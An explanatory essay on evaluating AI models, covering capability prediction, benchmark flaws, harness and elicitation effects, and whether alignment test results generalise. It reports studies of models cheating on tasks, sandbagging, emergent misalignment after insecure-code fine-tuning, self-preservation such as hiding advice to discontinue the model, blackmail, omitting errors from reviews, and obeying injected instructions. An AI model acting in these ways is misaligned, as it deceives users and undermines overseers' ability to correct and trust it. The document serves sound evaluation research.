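AUROC measures how well ADeLe predicts success. It is the probability that the assessor gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 15 models, the average was about 0.82 for new items from tasks the assessor was trained on and about 0.80 for items from other tasks. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

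The small fall on unseen tasks is encouraging, but AUROC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A model might succeed on only 70% of the items where its predicted chance of success was 90%. Ordering is also easier when items range from trivial to very hard, and a company's emails may vary less in difficulty. The tests also used early models, such as GPT-4o and o1, and the ADeLe Team has called for new versions of the method because much more powerful models and agents have since appeared.

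Item response models use a similar idea but estimate what each item requires from the answers of other models. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give each model one general ability θ_g and three more specific abilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ_g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + k₃θ₃ − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty and the k values show how much the item draws on each specific ability.

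Krumdick and colleagues fitted this formula to 55 models and tested it on 10 others, repeating this with 20 random splits of the models. For each new model, the program chose items one at a time, favouring those whose answers would most improve its predictions. After 16 items, it predicted the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 items, the error was below 6 points.

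The small number of items needed is consistent with the evidence for a strong general factor. But the 112 tasks were new only to the model under test. The other 55 models had already attempted them, and the difficulty estimates came from their answers. The method has the same problem as Epoch AI's index when no model has tried a task. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

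### Flawed and contaminated benchmarks

All these methods are affected by faults in the benchmarks they use. One common fault is contamination, where a model's training data include the test material. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a benchmark but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Errors in the answer key lower the scores of strong models. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%.

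Contamination may distort levels more than rankings. Zhu mentions a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged as contaminated left its ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but moved the index itself by 0.49 per year on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6. Contamination will distort rankings more if only some developers' training data contain the answers. It could also create a false general factor, since a developer whose data include the answers to one popular benchmark may well have the answers to others.

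Even an error-free benchmark can measure the wrong thing. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those their items required. On the team's scale of agreement, the best benchmark scored 40% and nine scored zero. The team used its own categories, so another scheme might give higher scores. Zhu also cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

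### The same model in another set-up

A model's score can change a great deal even on the same test when testers change how the model receives the task or gives its answer.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of the pattern test with 200 grids of symbols. The models either chose the missing cell from eight options or wrote it.

| Model | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
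|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models in one format and first in the other. Its improvement could be chance, but the other two models' scores probably fell too much for chance to explain. Haznitrama and colleagues had turned off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast because they otherwise ran out of space for their answers, so the comparison partly reflects the testers' settings.

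Changing the input can matter as much. In the box-search test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received pictures and 0.99 when it also received a text description that contained no new information about the boxes. With the text, GPT-5 kept track of its search almost perfectly, so someone who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that it couldn't.

With agents, the harness can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two results for the model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

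The 37-point gap comes from the difference in harnesses, not from progress in the model. The foundation uses the standard harness for comparisons because it puts every model under the same conditions. The other result shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with software that suits it. GPT-6 Astra's score and its rank among models could both be different in the email company's own harness.

A score can also depend on what testers count as success. METR relates a model's success rate to one kind of demand, task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours when those runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when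 they counted as successes.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even without the cheating. The example shows how a propensity, here the tendency to cheat, can affect a measure of capability. Similarly, an email agent that marks a complaint as resolved without sending the refund would pass if the tester checked the ticket, but fail if the tester checked the customer's bank account.

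### What a success and a failure show

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score shows that the model can solve nearly everything in ARC-AGI-3 with that harness. The 62.7% score doesn't show that the remaining environments were beyond the model, and the 99.9% score shows that most of them weren't.

A failure is weaker evidence than a success because a model can fail for reasons other than inability, such as a misread format, a missing tool, too few tokens or deliberate underperformance. Testers call trying to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation".

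A calculation with invented numbers shows how much elicitation matters. Suppose testers initially think it equally likely that a model can or can't do a certain task. If it can, their test has a 60% chance of showing it. If it can't, there is still a 2% chance that it appears to succeed, perhaps because the answer leaked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability is then

- after a success: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or about 97%;
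- after a failure: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or about 29%.

A success is almost conclusive evidence that a model has a capability, while a failure leaves a real chance that the model has it. If better elicitation raises a capable model's chance of passing from 60% to 95%, a failure reduces the probability that the model is capable to about 5%. Repeating the weaker test would help much less, because a missing tool or a confusing format would cause the same failure each time.

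A success is weaker evidence when cheating or leaked answers could explain it. In the same calculation, if these gave an incapable model a 30% chance of appearing to succeed, a success would raise the probability that the model is capable to only 67%. Testers therefore need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

Those records can also show whether the model made a serious attempt before failing, using the right tools and working until it ran out of options. Testers can also raise the token budget and try other harnesses. If the score keeps rising, they haven't yet found the limit of the model's ability. If it levels off under several well-designed set-ups, inability becomes a more likely explanation.

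Which harnesses matter depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to consider the best harness anyone might build. If the email company's agent fails to issue refunds, the company can't rely on it for refunds, even if the model would succeed in another harness. But before paying for a more capable model, the company should check whether the agent ever found the refund tool.

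## Does good or bad behaviour on one alignment test predict the others?

The email company's agent could know how to find and use the refund tool and still tell customers it had sent refunds when it hadn't. No published test covers exactly that situation, but there are many tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. They cover deception, flattery and harmful requests, among other things. Capability benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with one another. If alignment tests were as closely correlated, their published results would be a fair guide to how models compare on an untested behaviour.

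### Two studies with different answers

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours and found that models that did well on one usually did well on the others. They compare this pattern to the general factor in human intelligence. The test used 904 scenarios. In one, a user who claims experience with a startup accelerator presses the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the model shows exactly the problem the scenario tests for) to 5 (it handles the situation perfectly).

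OpenAI researchers found a much weaker pattern among their own models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of deception, flattery, factual accuracy, reward hacking (exploiting faults in how a task is scored) and other behaviours.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
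|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI |
| Tests | 37 behaviours in one benchmark | 33 separate evaluations |
| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.107 |
| Share of first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Share in random data | Rarely above 14.4% | 15.3% to 20.8% |

Both results are stronger than chance would produce. But if every pair of OpenAI's evaluations correlated at 0.107, the first component would account for only (1 + 32 × 0.107)/33, or 13%, of the variance. The observed share is larger because the correlations are uneven. Scores on some evaluations rise together, while others are unrelated or move the opposite way. An evaluation's name doesn't reliably show which others it correlates with. For instance, two tests of whether a model notices missing information correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking did not.

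The exception in Petrova and Burden's data was self-preservation, which correlated with the general component at −0.113. With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so it is safer to conclude only that a good general score is no evidence about self-preservation. Petrova and Burden interpret the correlation as showing that better-aligned models preserve themselves less. But if they scored self-preservation like the other behaviours, with 5 for the best conduct, a negative correlation would mean that the better models did slightly worse on it.

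### What each correlation would support

A company could use the aggregation formula from the research on human traits to calculate how much it can infer from each average correlation. The formula assumes the correlations are equal, which is only roughly true in the first study and less so in the second.

| Tests in the average | Correlation 0.54: with a new average | Correlation 0.54: with one new test | Correlation 0.107: with a new average | Correlation 0.107: with one new test |
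|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If individual tests correlated with each other at 0.54, even five tests would be useful. An average over many tests would correlate at 0.73 with a new test, so of two models, the one with the better average would also do better on the new test about 76% of the time.

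Even with a correlation of only 0.107 between individual tests, models' average scores on 33 tests would agree fairly well with their averages on 33 others. The average could therefore help a company choose the better model overall. But on one new behaviour, such as honesty about refunds, the model with the better average would outperform the other only about 59% of the time.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this directly by leaving out one evaluation at a time, calculating the first component from the rest and using it to predict how the models would rank on the missing one. The average rank correlation was 0.288, almost exactly what the formula gives for 32 tests.

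Better-chosen tests may predict more. The same researchers wrote an evaluation of seven "beneficial traits", including truthfulness and openness to correction. Its correlation with the other evaluations averaged 0.25, and its correlation with DeceptionBench, a separate test of deception, was 0.84. The comparison covered only 13 models, so the 0.84 could partly be luck.

Even the stronger correlation applies only to how models rank against each other. In Petrova and Burden's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, averaging 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness, which covers attempts to override a model's safeguards. Across all models, scores averaged 4.65 for harmful content and 2.56 for protecting privacy. A company that saw only the harmful-content scores could choose a good model and still badly underestimate how often it would reveal personal data.

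### Why the correlations differ so much

The range of models is probably a large part of the explanation. Petrova and Burden included models as different as Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 4.5 Opus, and overall scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. Of the models they tested, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini belong to the generations that OpenAI studied, and their scores differed by only 0.25.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, shared by all tests, and a part specific to the test. If the total variance is 1 and tests correlate at 0.54, the general part has a variance of 0.54 and the specific part 0.46. Among a narrower set of models with a general variance of g, the correlation would be

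g / (g + 0.46).

This equals 0.107 when g is about 0.055, a tenth of its original size. So the studies' results would match if the standard deviation of general alignment among OpenAI's models were about a third of that among the 24 models. The email company should therefore expect a general score to help less when comparing two recent models from one developer than when comparing a leading model with a weak one.

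The shared judge may also have raised the correlation. If the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gives higher scores to a careful, polite style, a model that writes this way will gain points on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden had people rate 50 of the conversations, and the raters' average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84. A further check found almost no bias towards Claude models. But the raters and the judge often disagreed about which faults occurred (their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a general impression could have influenced many of the scores.

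Other evidence shows that test design can create correlations. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they are meant to measure. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept did. OpenAI's evaluations varied more in format and grader than Petrova and Burden's scenarios did, which would tend to lower the correlations among OpenAI's evaluations.

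Small samples make both studies less certain. With more behaviours than models, the data can't reliably show how strongly each behaviour depends on the general component, though this alone would not produce a share of 60.2%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. Two safety measures had a rank correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models. When seven of the 18 were drawn at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

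### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Alignment tests can also agree because they all partly measure capability. Petrova and Burden compared their general alignment score with Epoch AI's capabilities index for 19 models and found a correlation of 0.72. The two measures therefore share about 52% of their variance (0.72²).

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. For example, a newer model may score higher on a truthfulness test simply because it knows more facts.

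If capability affects the 37 behaviours only through the general component, we can estimate what would remain without it. A typical behaviour shares 0.54 × 0.52, or 0.28, of its variance with capability. The correlation between two behaviours in equally capable models would then be

(0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36.

This rough estimate suggests that capability explains some of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained. Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the effect of capability from OpenAI's scores directly, using tests in science, mathematics and programming. The average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, and the correlation between predicted and actual order on a left-out evaluation fell from 0.288 to 0.165. Both remained above chance.

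More capable models don't always get higher safety scores. Wang and colleagues compared models on three tests for agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. In the table, 1 is the safest score, and the R-Judge column shows the share of harmless records that the model correctly labelled harmless.

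| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst R-Judge score. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails still scores well on AgentHarm, so this small model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge tended to blackmail people or leak information more often (the rank correlation between knowledge and good conduct was −0.44).

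The scoring rule also matters. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse than this, although they could partly tell safe from unsafe records. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of harmless records correctly identified had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge.

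The email company's agent will read messages from strangers, so InjecAgent is the most relevant of the three tests. Replacing it with another test, or with an average of all three, could lead the company to choose the wrong model. Wang and colleagues found the closest agreement between AgentHarm and a test of harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for knowledge, though with a wide margin of error. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence for a narrow property rather than for general safety.

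### When narrow training spreads

Correlations between test results across finished models can't show whether anything inside a model links its behaviours, because some developers may train more carefully than others against every kind of bad behaviour. Researchers can get better evidence by training one behaviour in one model and checking whether its other behaviours change, which is the kind of experiment needed under Khalidi's account of natural kinds.

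The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task causes harmful behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of this kind. How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards and 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

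Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the responses that earn more reward. A language model wrote conversations that combined 15 beneficial traits with 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply. For truthfulness in medicine, for example, a good reply might have to correct an unsupported claim.

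These conversations made up 5% of one model's training material, and the rest was ordinary. A comparison model was trained on only ordinary material, with the same amount of computing. The researchers then ran both models on 53 other evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Scores improved on evaluations including DeceptionBench and MASK, the test of honesty under pressure.

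A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Training on everything except health and science also improved results on health evaluations.

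In another control, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations, whereas they improved on seven when the researchers rewarded the traits. The conversations alone therefore can't explain the effect.

Refusals explain some of the difference between the two models. The trained model refused to answer in 23.9% of the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. On cases that both models answered, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average gain was 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured traits it had been trained on, and 0.06 on the other 13.

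With refusals left out, almost none of the gain remained on deception in written reasoning (0.613 to 0.610) or scheming (0.549 to 0.551). Refusing may be the right response in such tests, so leaving refusals out could hide a real improvement. But if an email agent learns to decline a task when it might otherwise deceive someone, it has learned something narrower than honesty, because it still doesn't tell the customer where the parcel is.

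The extra training also improved capabilities. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose by 4.7 points, and success on a programming benchmark rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. Greater capability could therefore explain some of the gains on the alignment tests, as in the comparisons between finished models.

### One persona behind many behaviours

The persona selection model, which Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed in 2026, may explain both kinds of spread. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, a model first learns from large amounts of text to imitate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users normally talk to. Training on a narrow task can then change that character, which changes how the model behaves in other situations.

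A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a careful character and 1% to a malicious one. The careful character would write a certain kind of insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of such code raises the probability of the malicious character to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. The malicious character's opinions then also become more likely in the model's output, even though the examples contained only code. Real fine-tuning adjusts parameters gradually and may not follow Bayes' rule.

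A third character, careful in everything except code, would fit the same examples equally well. This is Goodman's riddle again, because more examples of insecure code would never change the probability of this character relative to the malicious one. If the malicious one was ten times as likely at the start, it will stay ten times as likely. On this account, whether bad behaviour spreads depends largely on how likely each character was before the fine-tuning.

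Researchers have also found signs of such characters inside models. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a particular pattern in them can correspond to a feature of the text or the response. Researchers can strengthen a pattern by adding it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original list of activations, v is the pattern and α sets the strength of the change. This is called steering.

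Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that some patterns corresponded to toxic or hostile characters, and that strengthening them increased misaligned behaviour across many tasks. Tom Dupré la Tour, also at OpenAI, found patterns associated with explaining and giving advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened these patterns, and restoring them improved behaviour again. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite both results as support for the persona account, but they didn't measure such patterns in the models they trained.

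### Misalignment that stays narrow

If a persona always linked harmful behaviours, training on one narrow harmful behaviour should make most models harmful in other ways too. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this in 12 open-weight models, fine-tuning each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal. The DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. A judge model scored the completions, and a model counted as misaligned if it scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code.

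The researchers trained each model twice with different random starting points. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and three others did once. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. The leading models that companies use may therefore be more vulnerable than most of the models in this experiment.

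The timing is also a problem for the persona account. If a model learned to write insecure code by becoming a malicious character, the two changes should appear together. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any statistically significant misalignment appeared. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned. A small amount of misalignment could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that models can learn the narrow habit first and change their wider behaviour only with further training.

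The researchers also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Across 24 runs, insecure code made answers significantly less truthful in 13, caused misalignment in seven, and did both in five. If the two effects were independent, we would expect both in about four runs (7 × 13/24). These numbers are too small to rule out a connection, but they give little support to the idea that one persona controls both.

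Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, but only seven also became less truthful. The misalignment is less surprising because such advice is itself harmful and closely resembles some of the test sentences.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect with further fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. Across all 15 models, including the originals, harmful behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the harmful intentions the models stated and 0.79 with how harmful they rated themselves.

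The averages for the models trained on trivia show a less consistent pattern. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the score for harmful behaviour is based on the worst of ten replies to each prompt.

| Measure | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Correct answers removed nearly all the harmful intentions but left much of the harmful behaviour, mostly in the two smaller models. Only asking these models what they intended would not have revealed the remaining harmful behaviour. The correlations are high partly because the researchers created very harmful and fairly harmless versions of the same models, which produced a wide range of scores.

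### Safety tests before reinforcement learning

A stable alignment trait might also protect a model when later training rewards bad behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether scores on seven safety benchmarks predict this protection. They used 11 small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot that gives advice and a chatbot that discusses politics.

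In each setting, a model wrote several replies to a simulated user, and another model predicted how satisfied the user would be. Training then favoured the replies with higher ratings. Half the users wanted approval for a harmful plan or agreement with their political views. A model could get good ratings from them by giving them what they wanted, or by safer means such as asking thoughtful questions. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat these users than the other half.

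The table shows how this harm correlated with some of the benchmarks and with model size. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behaviour, so a useful benchmark should have a strong negative correlation with the harm.

| Measured before training | Therapy | General advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattery | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Avoiding discrimination | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
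| Ethical choices in text games | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Resistance to harmful prompts | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

The flattery test predicted behaviour well for the advice chatbot, where the model had to infer from a user's style that the user wanted approval. It didn't predict behaviour for the therapy chatbot, where the instructions explicitly described vulnerable users. Scores on the discrimination benchmark correlated positively with behaviour in some settings and negatively in others. With 11 models, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed moderate relationships.

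Larger models became less harmful than smaller ones as therapists but more harmful as general advisers. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the general advisers that they were therapists, the link between size and harm disappeared. The pattern from the therapy setting appeared only when they also described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seemed to respond better to explicit signs that they should be careful, and also to be better at noticing and exploiting subtle ones.

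Observing the models in the same settings before training didn't help much either. Three versions of Qwen1.5, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started out treating the users who wanted approval no more harmfully than other users. Training changed the 4-billion version more easily, and by the end it was treating those seeking approval much more harmfully than the two larger versions were.

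A benchmark measures how a model behaves with its current parameters. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters, so this result doesn't show that the benchmarks measured the original models badly. A company that plans to train its agent further on customer satisfaction ratings would need to test separately how vulnerable the agent is to that training.

### From a shared cause to a stable trait

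The experiments show that training one behaviour can change others, at least in some models. This is stronger evidence for a connection than correlations between developers' finished models, but it doesn't show that a finished model has one stable trait. Rewarding beneficial behaviour could improve both truthfulness and fairness but leave them as separate habits, so one could later weaken without the other.

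Steering provides more direct evidence because it changes a model's behaviour while its parameters stay fixed. If strengthening one internal pattern affects both deception and harmful advice, the two share a cause inside that model. Boyd would count that cause as part of a mechanism that keeps a cluster of properties together. But steering changes the pattern's strength artificially, and without steering that strength could vary from prompt to prompt. An agent whose writing all comes from a single honest persona could still lose that persona when the operator sets a sales target.

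Training that improves behaviour in several situations can also leave large differences between them. In the OpenAI experiment, beneficial-trait training reduced scheming from 68.0% to 39.4% of cases in one evaluation and deceptive tool use from 91.3% to 67.8% in another. The email company would have good reason to prefer the trained model to the comparison model, but would still need to check the agent's statements to customers about refunds against the payment records.

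## How much do a model's conduct, personality and values change with the situation?

Comparing the agent's statements with the payment records would show the company how often the agent misreports refunds, but not why. The company needs to know the cause to predict what the agent will do under a new sales target or new instructions. Researchers can find the cause by changing one part of a situation at a time and recording how the model's conduct changes, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend for propensities.

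### Varying twelve conditions

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning action on its own initiative against a norm or what people intend. In one workplace, an assistant selects the messages that a chief executive should read, and one of them recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, the assistant has to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. A judge model decided whether the behaviour had occurred, using a description written for that workplace.

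The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They called six of them strategic, because these should matter to an agent that pursues a goal:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal;
- whether people's plans conflict with that goal;
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction;
- whether people will review its actions;
- whether the unsanctioned action would work;
- whether anyone can read its reasoning.

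The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label around the model's reasoning. In total, the researchers collected 628,653 runs, each with a random combination of these factors. They then fitted the formula

P = σ(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)),

where P is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the success curve for capabilities. The baseline b differs for each model and workplace, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of factor i.

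Effects in this formula multiply the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. In percentage points, a rise from 1% to 5% is the same size as a rise from 50% to 54%, although the first makes the behaviour five times as common and the second makes it barely more common.

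Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on changes in behaviour because a single rate has too many explanations. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in 10% of runs. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found an odd prompt that could make it do almost anything. If the model still interferes after the researchers remove the threat to it, self-preservation is a poor explanation. A low rate is ambiguous too. A model that never interferes may be indifferent to its survival, or it may only be reluctant to disturb a process that people have set up. These two models could behave differently if the threat took another form.

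The way researchers build such tests can also bias the results. In the first versions of these workplaces, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers rewrote some of the workplaces about a dozen times. If they had tried each rewrite only in a scenario with a threat and stopped when a model misbehaved, they would have picked wording that happened to produce misbehaviour in that scenario. Removing the threat would then probably lower the rate of misbehaviour even if the threat had no effect. To limit this problem, called circular analysis, they tried each rewrite on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. That makes comparisons between factors fairer, but the rates are still a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers designed the workplaces to produce bad behaviour.

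### What moved the models

Goals and instructions had the largest effects. Models misbehaved more when they had a stated goal or when people's plans conflicted with it, and less when the instructions told them not to do things people would disapprove of. Instructions about acting independently also mattered. When either of the two goal factors clearly changed a model's behaviour in a given workplace, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats, and promises that the model's reasoning would be private, had less consistent effects.

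Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by calculating how much the strategic factors improved the formula's predictions on their own and how much they improved them when added to the other six. The average of these two contributions was slightly over half of the total improvement, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. This share did not clearly rise or fall with model capability. The researchers say it is unclear what to infer from these shares.

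In the experiment, whether an action would work had only a small effect on whether the models took it. For example, a model has less reason to withhold an email to keep someone from learning something if the sender will meet that person later the same day. The models may have been reacting to the prominent parts of the story instead of working out consequences. But the researchers described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs and often gave only a brief hint about whether an action would work, so the models may have missed the hint.

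The direction of an effect carried over between workplaces better than its size did. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of how they behaved in the chip-purchase workplace. They almost always sent the email there when there was no conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user to confirm first, even though time was short, which might be sensible caution. When the researchers left out this workplace and three others where the right conduct was debatable, the effects of goals became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

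Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. A company that assumed a mailbox full of irrelevant material affects all models alike could therefore expect an increase in this behaviour and see a decrease, or the reverse.

### Different models misbehave in different places

The models also differed in where they misbehaved. The table shows the percentage of runs with unsanctioned behaviour in four of the workplaces, for six of the models.

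| Model | Doesn't send the requested email | Recommends releasing a model that cheated | Hides advice to discontinue it | Leaves a wrong decision out of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 63 | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 89 | 0 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 100 | 2 | 9 |

In rank correlations calculated from the counts for all 23 models, not sending the email correlates at 0.63 with hiding the advice, at −0.13 with recommending the release, and at −0.52 with leaving out the wrong decision. A company that chose a model because it reliably sent emails would have tended to get one that left the wrong decision out of its reviews more often.

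Capability probably explains part of this. Many models recommended the release because they hadn't read all the records they were supposed to check, and some failures in the review came from confusion about the task. Hiding a message or holding back an email is more likely to be a choice. If testers could remove the failures caused by incompetence, the remaining propensities might correlate better. Until they do, a single "misbehaviour rate" averaged over such workplaces mixes incompetence with a propensity to misbehave, and a model with less of one may have more of the other.

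### Pressure and the name of a tool

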